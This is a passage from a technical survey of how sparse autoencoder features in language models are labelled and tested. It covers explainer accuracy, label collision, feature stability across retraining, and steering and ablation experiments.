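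| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

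For the two smaller models, the stronger explainers raised generative accuracy by 60% to 90%. For Gemma 2 27B, the gains were small, and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini at one layer. SAEExplainer has the highest value in every row, but its training rewarded labels whose generated texts strongly activated the feature, which is close to what this test measures. On a separate measure of how accurately labels capture activating inputs for Gemma 2 9B, it scores about the same as GPT-5 at the first layer (77.3 against 77.0) and lower at the second (84.3 against 86.3). Generative accuracy also favours narrow labels, since a label that names only one of a feature's triggers can still produce texts that activate the feature.

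A feature's label also depends on the prompt and the set of examples given to the explainer. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* leaves out the promoted tokens and forces the explainer to be concise. *np_acts-logits-general* gives fewer instructions and relies more on the explainer's ability. The "buffer" feature described earlier received a different label when the explainer was given weak activations as well as strong ones.

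People can also contribute labels on Neuronpedia, so a second label on a page may come from a person or from another model. One GPT-2 Small feature has the labels "proper nouns containing the pattern 'ico'" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "occurrences of the word 'ico' in various contexts" from GPT-4o-mini, the second of which is marked as requested by a bot. Both came from the same method. The page shows no example texts, so readers have little to help them choose between the labels. Showing who wrote a human label and what evidence they looked at would be as useful as showing the method and explainer for a machine label.

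The newest source of labels is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which pairs a verbalizer that translates activations into text with a model that translates the text back into activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) passed the directions of SAE features to a verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them. They call the trial "super unscientific", say they have no idea why it sometimes works, and warn that NLAs can produce incorrect explanations. The labels may be unreliable partly because verbalizers are trained on whole activation vectors, which usually combine many features, so a single feature's direction may be unlike anything in their training data.

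Neuronpedia also uses NLAs to score existing labels. One method converts the existing label and the verbalizer's text into vectors and computes their similarity. It doesn't use activations on test texts, so two similar labels can score high even if both are wrong. A browser should present this score as agreement between labels and keep it separate from fuzzing and detection scores. Another method translates the label into an activation vector and compares it with the feature's direction. Lin and Chanin report that this method's scores were almost always very bad.

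Labels generated from a feature's direction may still depend on labels generated from excerpts. Meng and colleagues trained their verbalizer on filtered Neuronpedia labels. A judge model found that labels from the verbalizer's best configuration agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Because the training and reference labels both came from Neuronpedia, the verbalizer may have learned Neuronpedia's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Some disagreements are still informative. For a feature that always activated most strongly on the token "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's was "forever".

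### Wording, scope or several meanings

Two labels with different words may make the same predictions. To find out, a browser can have a judge model apply both labels to a large set of texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of texts that the two labels fit, their disagreement is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If at least one label fits 200 texts and both fit 190 of them, $D$ is 5%. The labels probably differ only in wording if the judge's answers differ about as often when it applies the same label twice. Some of the texts should be ones that don't activate the feature, because the two "dashboard" labels, for example, might fit all the same excerpts about software and differ only on those about cars.

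When $D$ is large, the useful texts are those that exactly one label fits. The feature's activations on these texts separate the possible explanations.

| Texts that only label A fits | Texts that only label B fits | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature usually fires | Feature usually silent | A describes the feature better |
| Feature usually silent | Feature usually fires | B describes the feature better |
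| Feature usually fires | Feature usually fires | Several meanings, or a broader pattern that includes both |
| Feature usually silent | Feature usually silent | A narrower pattern where both labels fit, or two wrong labels |

Ten texts of each kind can be enough when the difference is clear. If the feature fires on eight of the first ten and one of the second ten, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. To test "con" against "science/tech", one text could be about fraud and contain "con", and another could describe a telescope without using that string. The tester would have to check how the model splits words into tokens, because a feature for the token "con" might not fire on "confessed" if that word is a single token.

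He and colleagues give an example in which one label is a special case of the other. Neuronpedia's label for a Gemma 2 9B feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and SAEExplainer's label described the Dart programming language and parts of its libraries. A text about an HTML button, which fits only Neuronpedia's label, gave an activation of 0, and a text about Dart gave 135.5. The HTML text is the more useful test, because the Dart text fits both labels. The Dart text also mentions five of the items in SAEExplainer's label, so it doesn't show which of them are needed to activate the feature. A text about asynchronous code in another language would help to find out.

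If a feature fires on both kinds of text, keeping only the better label would leave out part of what it does. *SAGE*, the testing agent mentioned earlier, keeps several explanations for this reason. *NeuronScope* (2026), a similar system for neurons with several meanings, groups a neuron's activations by meaning before writing the final labels. A browser could list the labels with the share of firings that each one covers, along with the equally important share that no label covers.

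Two explainers can also agree on a bad label. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B "consciousness". Neuronpedia lists the same method and the same excerpt for both labels. The excerpt is about a "metaphysical distinction between what is inside the box" and something else. If the excerpts came from philosophy texts, both explainers could make the same mistake.

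### Three labelling methods near chance

A small forum experiment in 2026 tested whether NLA descriptions could replace excerpts in labelling. It used 40 random features from a layer 41 dictionary of Gemma 3 27B, each with at least 15 activating examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three labels per feature: one from its five strongest excerpts, one from an NLA's descriptions of the activations at the strongest tokens, and one from only the last paragraph of those descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the labels in detection and fuzzing tests of 20 texts each. The positive examples were the feature's 6th to 15th strongest, and the negative examples came from other features.

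All three methods scored close to chance. An embedding test had similar results, and for about 40% of the labels, the texts on which the feature did not fire were on average more similar to the label than the texts on which it fired.

The experiment's author looked for features with very different labels and picked feature 62551 as an example. The label from excerpts described tokens in "Redbubble", the name of a print-on-demand website, or common function words in instructions for using the site. The label from NLA descriptions was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". The three strongest examples mentioned Redbubble. The fourth looked like the FAQ of a shop selling honey, which fits only the e-commerce label. The seventh was a release note about a bug fix and the eighth was an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian bandit, and neither label fits these. Choosing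 the better label would therefore still leave much of the feature unexplained.

The author objects to his own split of the examples. The labels came from the top five examples and the tests used the next ten, so labels that described only the strongest activations were bound to do badly. This split probably explains part of the result, but perhaps not all of it. In the larger comparison described earlier, labels from top examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73 on texts from every strength range. Also, for a feature that fires hundreds of times, the 6th to 15th strongest examples would still be near the top. The sampled features may have been unusually hard to describe, or the tests may have been faulty.

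Near-equal scores at chance level are also weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because a test that every label fails cannot rank the methods. A repeat of the test could randomly split each feature's examples between labelling and testing, so that both sets cover the same range of activation strengths. It could also include a few features with obvious triggers, to check that correct labels get high scores.

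### How much a shared label leaves open

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measures label collision by how much uncertainty remains about a feature's identity once a reader knows its label. If $N$ features carry labels $a$, and $n_a$ of them carry label $a$, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

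One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Take eight features whose labels divide them into groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Identifying one of eight features takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. After reading the label, the reader still has to choose among four features half of the time, which takes 2 bits, and between two features a quarter of the time, which takes 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

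$$\frac{4}{8} \times 2 + \frac{2}{8} \times 1 + \frac{1}{8} \times 0 + \frac{1}{8} \times 0 = 1.25$$

so the labels resolve 1.75 of the 3 bits. This holds even if every label is accurate.

McCann applied the formula to 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled for a project on circuits. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. Identifying a feature took 9.50 bits, and the labels left 2.85 of them unresolved, which is like choosing among about seven equally likely features.

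The average label covers 3.07 features, but this understates how much label sharing a reader will encounter, because a randomly chosen feature is more likely to have a widely shared label. Based on the paper's list of the 15 most common labels, a randomly chosen feature's label covers more than 20 features on average. McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, or 747 in total, but only 722 remained in the sample. The one duplicate McCann mentions doesn't explain the difference.

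Exact string matching can overstate or understate the uncertainty left by a shared label. The experts attached notes to 70 features, and some of the "plural nouns" features had notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". A reader who sees these notes has less uncertainty than the formula indicates. Exact matching also counts "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) as three labels, although they may well mean the same thing.

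The corpus also concentrates on grammar. The 15 most common labels, which cover 45% of the features, all concern singular and plural forms, gender or similar points. McCann attributes the more frequent label sharing among the Gemma features largely to this kind of concentration. A random sample from a dictionary would include many other subjects and probably fewer shared labels per thousand features. But a full dictionary has far more features. If 131,072 features had 30,000 distinct labels, at least 2.1 of the 17 bits needed to identify a feature would remain unresolved on average.

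Another concern is that pooling two models and many layers may overstate the uncertainty readers face, since a feature page already shows the model and the layer. Labels still leave uncertainty when the models are separated, resolving 61.8% of it within Gemma and 80.9% within Pythia, compared with 70.0% for the pooled set. Layers make more of a difference, since 60 of the 106 labels that occur more than once span at least two layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and model component, or about 5.6 per combination. The counts for the 15 most common labels imply that at least 0.84 of the 2.85 bits would remain even if readers knew each feature's layer and component. The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation ignores the other 220 labels.

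McCann expects machine labels to collide at least as often as the experts' labels but did not measure this. Exact matches could be rarer among machine labels, because the experts used a small vocabulary of grammatical terms, whereas explainers often write long phrases. Methods that force short labels are more prone to collision. Neuronpedia lists three features of Llama 3.1 8B, at layers 19, 23 and 27, that all have the label "cute". These may represent one concept that passes through successive layers, and McCann thinks this kind of collision may be harmless. Meng and colleagues found nearly matching labels within one layer. Their verbalizer produced "accessing information or services" and "more information" for two features whose directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.002).

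Features that share a label can also have multiple meanings. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat concepts as sets of data points and describe their relation to SAE units as many-to-many. They show that finding a unit for a concept and finding a concept for a unit need not give matching answers. A search for "plural nouns" may therefore return just one of many features for plurals, and that feature may also represent other concepts.

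### Discrimination scoring and a panel for shared labels

The usual explanation scores test one feature at a time, so 101 features labelled "plural nouns" could all score 0.95. McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests whether a label distinguishes its feature $f$ from similar features. The program first finds the $k$ features whose firings overlap most with those of $f$. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. For each of these neighbours $g$, it samples pairs of texts: $t^+$, on which $f$ fires and $g$ doesn't, and $t^-$, on which $g$ fires and $f$ doesn't. A judge $J$ uses the label $E(f)$ to estimate how likely $f$ is to fire on each text, and the score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

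$$S_{disc} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\right]$$

A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, but the formula counts ties as failures. If the judge gives every text with a plural noun a probability of 0.95, for example, the score is 0. Counting a tie as half a success, as AUROC does, corrects this and gives 0.5.

With that correction, two features with the same label can't both score well against each other. Whenever the judge ranks a pair of texts correctly for one feature, it ranks that pair wrongly for the other, so the two scores add up to 1. Both scores can improve only if the labels become different.

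With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge assesses 64 texts per feature. McCann estimates that this costs roughly 32 times as much as a detection score, but that seems too high for the tests that browsers run, since a fuzzing score on Neuronpedia already uses 200 contexts. At the detection price given earlier, assessing 64 texts per feature would cost about $380 per 100,000 features, if the judge can handle the texts in batches. The larger drawback is noise, since a score of 0.8 from 32 pairs has a margin of error of about ±0.14.

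McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is easy to compute, but a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009 if 101 features shared the label, however accurate it was. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to the label, because only exact matches are counted.

A "features with this label" panel would be more useful than either number alone. The entries below are invented examples for a feature labelled "plural nouns".

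| Other feature | Location | Overlap of firings | Texts that separate it from this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Same dictionary | 0.45 | B fires on plurals in biology, this feature on plurals in algebra |
| C | Same dictionary | 0.02 | C fires on plurals in French and Spanish |
| D | Next layer | 0.97 | Almost none; possibly the same concept |

The panel should select features by label as well as by overlap. Feature C's firings barely overlap with this feature's, so it would probably not be among the eight neighbours in a discrimination test, but a reader who searches for "plural nouns" could easily mistake one for the other. On some pages, Neuronpedia already has a panel for features with similar directions, but it would not include the two features about information that Meng and colleagues found. A panel for shared labels should also include close paraphrases and give the total number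 of matches when it can list only a few.

### Does the feature reappear after retraining?

SAE training starts from random values, and a second run on the same data can produce different features. A label may therefore describe something that exists in only one dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, and varied only the starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. For feature $i$ and the $N = 95$ other SAEs, the reappearance rate is

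$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

They call a feature stable if the rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. In the main set-up, about 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, with the rest in between. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE also mattered, and only 3% to 5% were unstable with the JumpReLU function that Gemma Scope uses.

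Stability detects a problem that explanation scores miss. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but feature labels could still get high detection scores. Heap and colleagues had found a similar result for fuzzing scores.

Unstable features also have different labels from stable ones. Among features with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 told the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy, although this test had only 100 labels. A detection score above 0.7 doesn't guarantee that a label is precise. As the paper describes the detection test, 12 of the 14 contexts for each feature were chosen for their activations and only two at random, so a label that fitted every text would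 score about 86%.

An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed. An SAE can describe the same plane with many different sets of directions. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 25%. For unstable features like these, a claim about the group may be more reliable than a claim about one feature.

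A stability mark on a feature page would therefore show whether a similar direction is likely to appear in another SAE with the same settings, but not that the label is right, since a stable feature can have a wrong label. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 also still differ considerably. The match leaves out the encoder, so the two features may fire on different texts. To check whether the label also fits the matching features, a browser could test it on their activations, or label them separately and compare the results.

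Few groups will train 96 SAEs for every layer, so a browser should show the number of runs. A feature that reappears in all five retrained SAEs could still have a true reappearance rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it reappears in 95 out of 95, the lower limit is about 97%. A browser could show "Reappeared in 5 of 5 runs, cosine similarity at least 0.7", which would take little more space than "stable" and let readers judge the strength of the evidence.

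## Steering tests and other evidence about a feature's effects

Researchers often use a feature's label to predict how the feature affects the model's output, but the explainer usually wrote that label from texts on which the feature fires. Those texts may not show the feature's effect, because the encoder determines where the feature fires, while the feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and the later layers.

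*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war, which a reader who saw only the label "business competition" would not have predicted. The descriptions of the feature's inputs and its effect are both accurate, and together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

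A label can fit a feature perfectly even when the feature has no effect on the output. Suppose two features always fire together and equally strongly on French text, but the later layers use only one of them. The label "French text" fits both, and both correlate with French output, but amplifying the unused one doesn't change the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this example and proves a more general result. Natural text shows how the output responds only along the directions in which activations vary on that text. If an intervention moves activations in a different direction, a score based on natural activations and outputs generally can't determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

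In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a feature-importance method that uses only natural activations and outputs, ranked one feature first for this task and another 23rd. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues selected this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates a mismatch between rank and effect but doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

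### Promoted tokens, steering and ablation

The cheapest output evidence is the list of promoted and suppressed tokens. A program normalises the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ in the way the model normalises its final activations, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$$

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest values in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest. For example, leaving out the normalisation, let $d_i$ be $(0.8,\,0.6)$, the row for "tea" be $(2,\,1)$ and the row for "car" be $(-1,\,1)$. The feature then promotes "tea" with a value of 2.2 and slightly suppresses "car" with a value of −0.2.

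This method needs no input text, but it ignores the layers after the feature. Its values also don't give the actual changes in the logits, because the model normalises its whole activation vector rather than a single feature's direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a slower alternative that includes the later layers. It holds the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most on average.

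Steering and ablation both edit the activation vector $x$ while the model is running:

$$x' = x + \delta\,d_i$$

They differ only in the amount $\delta$. Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's current activation, $m_i$ is its maximum activation on a corpus, and $\alpha$ is the chosen strength.

| Operation | $\delta$ | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | $\alpha m_i$ | The effect of adding a fixed amount, even where the feature is silent |
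| Clamping, a form of steering | $c - f_i(x)$ | The effect of holding the activation at a value $c$ |
| Ablation | $-f_i(x)$ | What the feature contributes to this particular text |

For a feature with a maximum activation of 40 and a current activation of 10, steering at half the maximum adds 20, clamping to 20 adds 10, and ablation subtracts 10. The remaining layers then process $x'$, and the tester compares the new token probabilities or the generated text with those from an unedited run.

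Ablating a feature has no effect on text where the feature is inactive, so the test needs prompts that activate it. Ablation can also underestimate a feature's importance if other features carry the same information. Steering works on any prompt, but it can push activations to values they never reach on natural text.

For small edits, the model's gradient predicts the result without a separate run for each feature. If $F(x)$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, then

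$$F(x') - F(x) \approx \delta\,d_i^{\top}\nabla F(x)$$

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from a linear regression on the features' activations, using four language models and eleven tasks. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression did worse partly because it used only the last token of each prompt. It therefore predicted no change for features that had fired earlier, and the comparison counted these predictions as wrong.

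### A steering test that a label can fail

Before running a steering test, testers should write down what they expect to see if the label is correct, for example that the steered text will mention coffee. Otherwise almost any change in the output can seem to confirm the label. The test also needs several comparisons.

| Part of the test | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Ten varied prompts | One prompt already invites the theme |
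| Strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the feature's maximum activation | One strength happens to work, or is too weak to show anything |
| An unsteered run | The model would have written about the theme anyway |
| A random direction of equal size | Any disturbance would have changed the text |
| A feature with a similar label | The effect belongs to a group of related features |
| Judges who see the outputs in random order, without their sources | The judge expects the steered text to fit |

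At one chosen strength, a judge sees four outputs for each prompt and picks the one that best matches the prediction. A judge who guesses is right a quarter of the time and has about a 2% chance of being right on six or more of ten prompts, so six could be the pass mark. If the tester tries all four strengths and reports only the best, the chance of a false pass rises to nearly 8%. To avoid this, the tester can choose the strength on one set of prompts and run the test on another.

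A random direction is a weak baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction the model uses, so steering with it may change the text very little. The judge could then pick the feature's output just because it is unusual. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing features at strengths that changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A test could include two random directions, one matched to the feature in size and the other in KL divergence.

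Comparing a feature with one that has a similar label is a more demanding test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared features with a probing direction, which a classifier learns for recognising the target behaviour. Features whose directions were close to this one tended to steer about equally well. If a feature labelled "coffee culture" steers no better towards cafés than one labelled "coffee", the test supports the theme they share but not the more specific label.

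### Reading the four outcomes

Input tests and steering tests can give different answers, so a page should report them separately.

| | Right about outputs | Wrong about outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about inputs** | The label can be used to find text and to predict steering, within the tested range. | The label can be used to find text. The feature needs a second label for its effect, or may have no effect that words can describe. |
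| **Wrong about inputs** | The label describes what the feature promotes. It can guide steering but not searches for text that activates the feature. | The label should go. If it fails in the same way on both sides, the failures may suggest a better one. |

The feature for business competition and war belongs at the top right if its label mentions only business. The earlier feature for words about reputation, which had no simple pattern in its input, belongs at the bottom left if its label is "reputation".

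"Wrong about outputs" should mean that steering produced something other than the predicted effect. If steering produced no visible effect, the strength may have been too low. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond within the tested range. The experiments excluded features with very little influence on the output, so the shares among all features could be higher. When steering has no visible effect, a page should record the result as "no effect up to strength 2" and leave the label's claim about outputs undecided.

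### How well input labels predict effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how often a label identifies its feature's effect. They steered a model with the labelled feature and with two random ones, generated 12 short texts for each, and asked GPT-4o mini which set matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAEs on the main activations of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini chose the right set 49% of the time when the labels were written from activating texts, and 57% when they were written from tokens the feature promotes.

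Labels from inputs therefore carry only a little information about outputs. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognise the right set, 49% corresponds to recognising it in about a quarter of cases. Labels from promoted tokens have an advantage in this test because the steered text is likely to contain some of those tokens. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both inputs and outputs.

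The same researchers compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The labels were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. One MLP feature had an input label about political events and an output label about days, weeks and months. The comparison included only labels that had passed both an input test and an output test, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

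Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked a related question about whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score was a judge model's accuracy at predicting from labels where features fire. For the steering score, another judge rated steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

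$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer gets zero if it is fluent but ignores the concept, or if it uses the right words but makes no sense. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths on five instructions and used five other instructions for the final score.

Kendall's $\tau_b$ measures agreement between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores. It is 1 if both scores put the SAEs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Here it was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419, so in a randomly chosen pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. $\tau_b$ was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and not clearly different from zero at the other sparsity levels, although each level had only 15 SAEs.

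Average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, but roughly doubled when Wang and colleagues selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This fits the finding in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that features steer better if the tokens they promote match their effect on generated text. Features whose promoted tokens matched the text that activates them were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant.

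Wang and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after this selection. Their evidence is a $\tau_b$ of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, which differs from the final steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but steers better both before and after. Interpretability could therefore predict the final score without predicting the gain.

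A high average explanation score is therefore a poor substitute for a steering test. The 90 data points are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show how often an individual label is wrong about a feature's effect on outputs.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The basic method worked. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but it wrote about coffee when they turned up a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

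Other features were less predictable:

| Label | Steering coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | 1, then 2 | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, then to tennis |
| "references to the effects of coffee on health" | 5, then 6 and 8 | The favourite drink became coffee, then hot tea, with faulty grammar at 8 |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin and stayed there |
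| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | −20 | A story about a funeral avoided the word "coffin" and used "casket" |

The last case is the most informative. The feature also fired on "coffin", which suggested that it responds to the letters "coff". Suppressing the feature removed the word "coffin" but not the idea of a coffin, which supports that reading. The label was wrong in the same way about the feature's inputs and its outputs.

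Two other features, at layers 6 and 19, had the same label, "references to coffee", but the three had different activation patterns and steered the model differently. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect.

The tennis example is harder to interpret because it compares only one output with steering and one without, and the model chooses its words partly at random. Any small disturbance might also have turned baseball into soccer. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show whether the change had anything to do with tennis, and repeated runs would show how often it happens.

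The coefficients are also hard to compare across features. According to the paper's appendix, they multiply the feature's direction without being scaled by its usual activation. Coffee features in deeper layers had stronger activations, so a coefficient of 5 may be large for one feature and small for another. This choice of units could explain some of the apparent fragility, but not the change from coffee to tea between coefficients of 5 and 6, which happened within a single feature.

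Ronge and colleagues describe their cases as chosen examples and do not estimate failure rates. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use steering for safety. For feature browsers, the examples show that success at one setting is weak evidence that steering will work at other strengths or on other prompts.

### Features that direct attention

Some features may have no label that describes their effect, because they don't promote any recognisable group of words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested for this using only the weights of the SAE and the language model. They counted a feature as semantic if its ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three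 conditions.

These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The spelling condition may also exclude features that promote synonyms with dissimilar spellings. The variation across layers depends less on the cut-offs. Semantic features were most common in the early and late layers of the Gemma models, while in Llama 3.1 8B their share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

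Liu and Deng then used ablation to test whether the promoted tokens predicted real effects. They removed up to 100 semantic features per layer, each on a prompt that strongly activated it, and measured the change in the logit of its most promoted token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. Promoted tokens are therefore good evidence when they form a clear group. Non-semantic features may still have large effects on other tokens, since the test measured only one.

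One possible effect is on attention, the mechanism by which a token collects information from earlier tokens. Each attention head computes a query for what a token is looking for and a key for what each token offers. Liu and Deng multiplied the features' directions by the next layer's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to estimate how strongly feature $i$ on one token draws attention to feature $j$ on another:

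$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_Q, \quad k_j = \mathrm{Norm}(d_j)\,W_K$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Some features concentrated nearly all their estimated attention on ten others. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern at its position far more than removing a comparison feature did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. A steering view that shows only generated text could easily miss this role. A browser could instead show which heads the feature influences and which tokens they attend to before and after ablation.

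### Testing many features by ablation

When researchers test many features, some will pass by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that causal interventions don't solve this problem by themselves. If 89 features have no effect on a task and each has a 5% chance of passing, four or five will pass on average. If every label in a dictionary of 131,072 features were wrong about the feature's effect on outputs, about 2,600 would still pass a steering test with a 2% false-pass rate.

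*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop poster by Khera, combines ablation with a statistical test that researchers can stop at any time without making false positives more likely. The test runs the model with and without a feature on one prompt after another, updating a number called an e-value. If the feature is unnecessary for the task, the expected e-value is at most 1 however long the test runs, so a large e-value is evidence that the feature matters.

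A procedure called e-BH then decides which features pass. With $K$ candidates and a target $\alpha$ for the expected share of false discoveries (here not a steering strength), it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \geq \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

The top $k$ features pass. This works even if the features' results are related, which matters because many SAE features fire together.

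Khera applied the test to 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on a task that requires identifying which of two people receives something. Six passed at a target of 5%, so each must have had an e-value of at least about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Model-X knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no link to the outcome, selected none of the candidates. The comparison may put knockoffs at a disadvantage, because the copies were made on the assumption that feature values follow a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE features are zero on most tokens.

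The test checks whether features are necessary for a task but does not check the wording of their labels. The 83 features that failed may have effects too small to detect or effects that other features can replace. Researchers could use the same procedure to test labels by making a specific prediction for each feature. For example, they could predict that ablating the "coffee" feature lowers the probability of "coffee" more than ablating a feature with a similar label does.

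### How much a vivid output proves

Steering is the most direct way to check whether a label correctly describes a feature's effect on outputs, because it changes one thing inside the model and keeps the prompt the same. Guo and colleagues' result shows that activation evidence can't replace steering. Ronge and colleagues also point to a footnote in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where activation predicted the effect of ablation much worse than a gradient-based estimate did. They conclude that researchers should pay more attention to what features do and less to what they appear to represent.

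A steering test with many outputs can easily produce a striking one by chance. Ten prompts at four strengths give 40 outputs. If each had a 5% chance of mentioning the theme even if the feature had no effect, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 87%. A reader shown only a screenshot of that output could not distinguish the feature from one that works every time.

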